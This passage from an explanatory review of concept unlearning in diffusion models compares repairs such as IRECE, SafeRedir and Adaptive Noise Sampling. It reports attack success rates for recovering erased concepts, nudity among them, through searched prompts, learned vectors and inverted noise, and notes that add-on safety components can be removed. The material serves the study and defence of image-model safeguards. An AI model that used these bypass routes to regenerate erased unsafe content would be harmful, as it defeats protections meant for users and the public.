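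IRECE, which Weng and colleagues proposed for inverted noise, changes the latent directly. About a fifth of the way through generation, it checks which regions respond to the erased concept's name in cross-attention. It marks the strongest ones in a mask $M$ and replaces them with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication at each position separately. The unlearned model then fills the gap to complete the picture. In some published examples, an airplane or ship disappeared, while cats and horses were replaced by something else.

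The table shows concept reproduction rates in percent for noises inverted on the unlearned model and run with an empty prompt.

| Model | Without IRECE | With IRECE | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.8 | 62% |
| Receler | 94.4 | 42.2 | 52.2 | 55% |
| UCE | 94.9 | 54.4 | 40.5 | 43% |

The abstract claims a reduction of "up to 40%", which is wrong by either measure because the smallest drop was about 40 percentage points. But the route remains open, because the object still appeared in a third to a half of the images.

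IRECE also needs a model that still links the concept's name to the right part of the picture. This is the original Stable Diffusion in the paper's main description, but the unlearned model in the supplement's white-box tests. The paper tests IRECE only on objects, which occupy a limited region. Van Gogh's style covers the whole canvas, so masking all of it would replace the entire picture with noise.

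SafeRedir and IRECE are both safety components, because the program that runs the generator applies them from outside. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Removing SafeRedir leaves the original model, while removing IRECE leaves the unlearned model with its old leak.

SafeRedir can also be added to a model that has already unlearned the concept. This reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity with every unlearning method tested, whereas the word-based guidance sometimes interfered with unlearning. With ConceptPrune, the rate fell from 100% to about 17%. Someone who removed SafeRedir would still face the earlier edit, but ConceptPrune's edit alone had stopped none of these attacks.

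### Training on the seeds that still fail

Adaptive Noise Sampling, from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, changes how unlearning chooses its training examples. Before each update, it generates images from 20 random starting noises and has a classifier rate how clearly each one shows the concept. If $A_i$ is the rating for noise $i$ and $\bar A$ the average of all 20, the noise gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A+\gamma}$$

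The small constant $\gamma$ prevents division by zero once the concept has almost disappeared. Suppose two of the noises score 0.9 and the other 18 score 0.02. The average is 0.108, so the two failures get weights of about 8.3 and the rest about 0.2. The method then updates the model using only the four noises with the highest weights.

Komaei Koma and colleagues added this to four unlearning methods and repeated their test of 200 nudity prompts with 20 seeds each. They used one detector for training and another to evaluate the results, so the model couldn't succeed just by exploiting the first detector's mistakes.

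| Method | Failures in 4,000 images, before | Failures, after | Failures after passing the fixed seed, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7 | 2 |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4 | 0.5 |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25 | 10 |
| Receler | 693 | 326 | 12 | 6 |

Even the best result leaves some leakage. A prompt with a 0.5% chance of failing on each seed would have about a 22% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. Komaei Koma and colleagues say their results show reduced leakage, not certified removal.

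For objects, the new sampling instead helped by protecting the other objects better, especially with Receler, where recognition of them rose from 72.5% to 79.9%. This is probably because concentrating on the remaining failures avoids unnecessary updates. The erased object was already recognisable in at most 1.2% of images before the change, and the new sampling raised that rate slightly for three of the four methods.

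The method also lowered the success rates of Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, and it reduced nudity in tests on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. It can't be added to UCE, which calculates its edit in one step and has no training examples to choose. The reported attacks didn't include inverted noise. Success with random seeds wouldn't show that the method resists inverted noise, because inversion can find starting noises that random sampling would almost never draw.

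### The repairs side by side

The next table gives one published result for each repair and route, as the percentage of images or attempts in which the concept returned. The figures for Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO come mostly from independent tests such as RECORD, RECALL and *TINA+*. The table shows where each repair leaks, but it can't be used to rank the repairs because the concepts and attacks differ. "Not tested" means that none of these studies reports a result. The last column names any part that someone with the model's files could leave out or replace.

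| Repair | Searched prompts | Learned vectors | Picture as input | Inverted noise | Ordinary seeds | Removable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 93.2 (nudity) | 59.2 (nudity) | 20 (church) | 94.4 (objects) | 17.3 (nudity) | Added modules, if kept separate |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.0 (church) | 100.0 (church) | 62 (church) | 92.4 (nudity) | not tested | Text encoder |
| STEREO | 10.0 (church) | 6.3 (several concepts) | 21.2 (several concepts, half-finished pictures) | 78.0 (church) | not tested | None |
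| CASE | 34.7 (nudity) | 23.2 (nudity) | not tested | not tested | not tested | None |
| SafeRedir | 50.2 (Van Gogh) | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | The whole repair |
| IRECE, added to UCE | not tested | not tested | not tested | 54.4 (objects) | not tested | The whole repair |
| Adaptive Noise Sampling, added to ESD | Lower than before | not tested | not tested | not tested | 5.0 (nudity) | None |

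STEREO comes closest to closing the text route. The forgotten concept rarely returns through searched prompts or learned vectors, but it does return through inverted noise. CASE, SafeRedir and Adaptive Noise Sampling have no results for either kind of image-based input, so nobody yet knows whether they closed a route or only moved the leak.

### What a certificate covers

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose supplementing attack success rates with a statistical upper bound on leakage, because a success rate depends on how long the tester searches. When they raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, the average success rate rose from 0% to 8% for ESD and from 0% to 65% for UCE, and neither had levelled off.

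The certificate covers a neighbourhood of the concept's text vector $x_c$:

$$S_r(c)=\{x_c+U_c\,a:\lVert a\rVert_2\le r\}$$

The columns of $U_c$ are directions related to the concept, and $r$ limits how far the vector may move. The certificate estimates how likely the model is to show the concept when the text vector is drawn at random from this neighbourhood and the starting noise is also random. In the experiments, the text vectors moved along a single direction, which a simple classifier had learned from prompts with and without the concept.

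One classifier checks whether each shifted vector still represents the concept, and a second checks the resulting image. With 99% confidence, the true leakage rate is then supposed to be at most

$$B=\hat p_{\text{text}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+0.04$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of shifted vectors that no longer represent the concept, $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of images that show the concept, and $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the two classifiers' error rates. The method cautiously counts the vectors in $\hat p_{\text{text}}$ as possible leaks. The last 0.04 allows for sampling error.

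Mansi and colleagues work through an example with violence in unedited SDXL-Turbo:

$$0.268+0.158+0.134+0.137+0.04=0.737$$

The second classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the images, but the bound is 73.7%. A high bound can therefore come from a leaky model or from imprecise measurement.

The team tested six unlearning methods on 10 painting styles, 3 kinds of unsafe content and 10 celebrities. Each table cell gives two percentages, first the highest average success rate among three prompt attacks on SD-Turbo and then the certified bound. SSD weakens the weights most important to the data being forgotten, and CoGFD separates a concept from related features.

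| Method | Styles | Unsafe content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 38.4 / 39.5 | 27.9 / 28.9 | 6.9 / 10.5 |
| ESD | 60.0 / 63.7 | 19.4 / 20.8 | 40.0 / 55.2 |
| MACE | 50.2 / 42.7 | 25.0 / 21.9 | 15.0 / 53.6 |
| SSD | 38.3 / 54.6 | 46.7 / 71.1 | 13.3 / 65.2 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 5.1 | 48.3 / 49.2 | 3.4 / 5.3 |
| CoGFD | 5.4 / 8.2 | 18.9 / 19.5 | 8.6 / 9.5 |

Across SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, the bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of 36 cases. An upper bound should lie above the measured rate, so the gap doesn't show that any leakage exists, although Mansi and colleagues take it as evidence that attacks miss substantial leakage. For MACE and celebrities, the true rate could be 15%, 50% or another value below the bound.

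In the other four cases, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average over random vectors in the neighbourhood. A tester who searches for the worst vector can do much better than average, and can also leave the neighbourhood. Mansi and colleagues found that the prompts in these cases were barely coherent and suggest that their chosen direction missed those prompts.

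The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the experiments don't fully meet. The statistics require independent samples, but the roughly 138,000 text vectors for each concept came from only 600 prompts, with about 230 variants of each. The classifiers' error rates must also hold for the shifted vectors and the images made from them, which may differ from the examples used to measure those rates.

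Some of the published bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. In the SDXL-Turbo example for violence, the text terms and sampling allowance add up to 44.2%, and editing the denoiser can't reduce them. But concept ablation on the same model has an average bound of 16.8% across the three kinds of unsafe content, so the three bounds add up to 50.4%. If the text terms for violence are the same after concept ablation, the other two kinds have at most 6.2% between them, which is less than their combined sampling allowance of 8%. The published figures may leave out some error terms, in which case they are not upper bounds.

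Even a perfect certificate of this kind would not cover image inputs, because its formula takes only a text vector and random noise. An image-prompt adapter adds keys and values that the neighbourhood doesn't contain. Inversion uses a specific starting noise that random sampling has practically no chance of drawing. The certified rate could therefore be zero even if an inverted picture of a tench brought the fish back every time. Certifying the image route would require a defined set of pictures and a way to separate what they supply from what the model has retained.

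### What stronger forgetting costs

A repair can also appear to work because it damages the model. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues tested this in *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), using 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had unlearned nudity. They gave each version harmless prompts that combine several things, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", and checked whether the images showed the right objects in the right colours, positions and numbers.

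The table shows a selection. The composition column is the average over eight kinds of task, and the neutral prompts column uses unsafe prompts rewritten to remove the nudity. Both give the change from the unedited model. The last column is FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better.

| Model | Nudity suppressed (%) | Composition | Neutral prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
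| Unedited | 0.0 | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0 | −6.7% | −4.0% | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign, milder version | 100.0 | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100.0 | −48.2% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
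| Scissorhands | 100.0 | −63.2% | −80.6% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn shows why ordinary quality checks aren't enough. Its FID is close to the unedited model's, and on a second benchmark it drew single objects correctly 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than the unedited model. But its accuracy on prompts with two objects fell from 35.1% to 19.9%, and it often left out the first object. This is a plausible side effect of training the text encoder to resist adversarial wording, because the encoder also has to combine the words of a prompt.

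Spatial relations declined most, by an average of 41.4% across the 17 versions, while shape declined by only 9.9%. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between forgetting and composition, but their results include clear exceptions. ACE and the milder version of ResAlign suppressed almost all the nudity with little or no loss in composition, and MACE did worse than UCE at both suppressing nudity and preserving composition. However, ACE lost 14.7% on neutral prompts, so its damage was concentrated near the erased concept.

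UCE's low compute use is less of an advantage because learned vectors and inverted noise easily bring erased concepts back. Scissorhands was the hardest model for RECORD to attack, but in the second benchmark it drew a single requested object correctly only 4.4% of the time. The version in that benchmark had unlearned nudity, while RECORD's targets were objects. Even so, the figure supports Beerens and colleagues' explanation that general damage made the model hard to attack.
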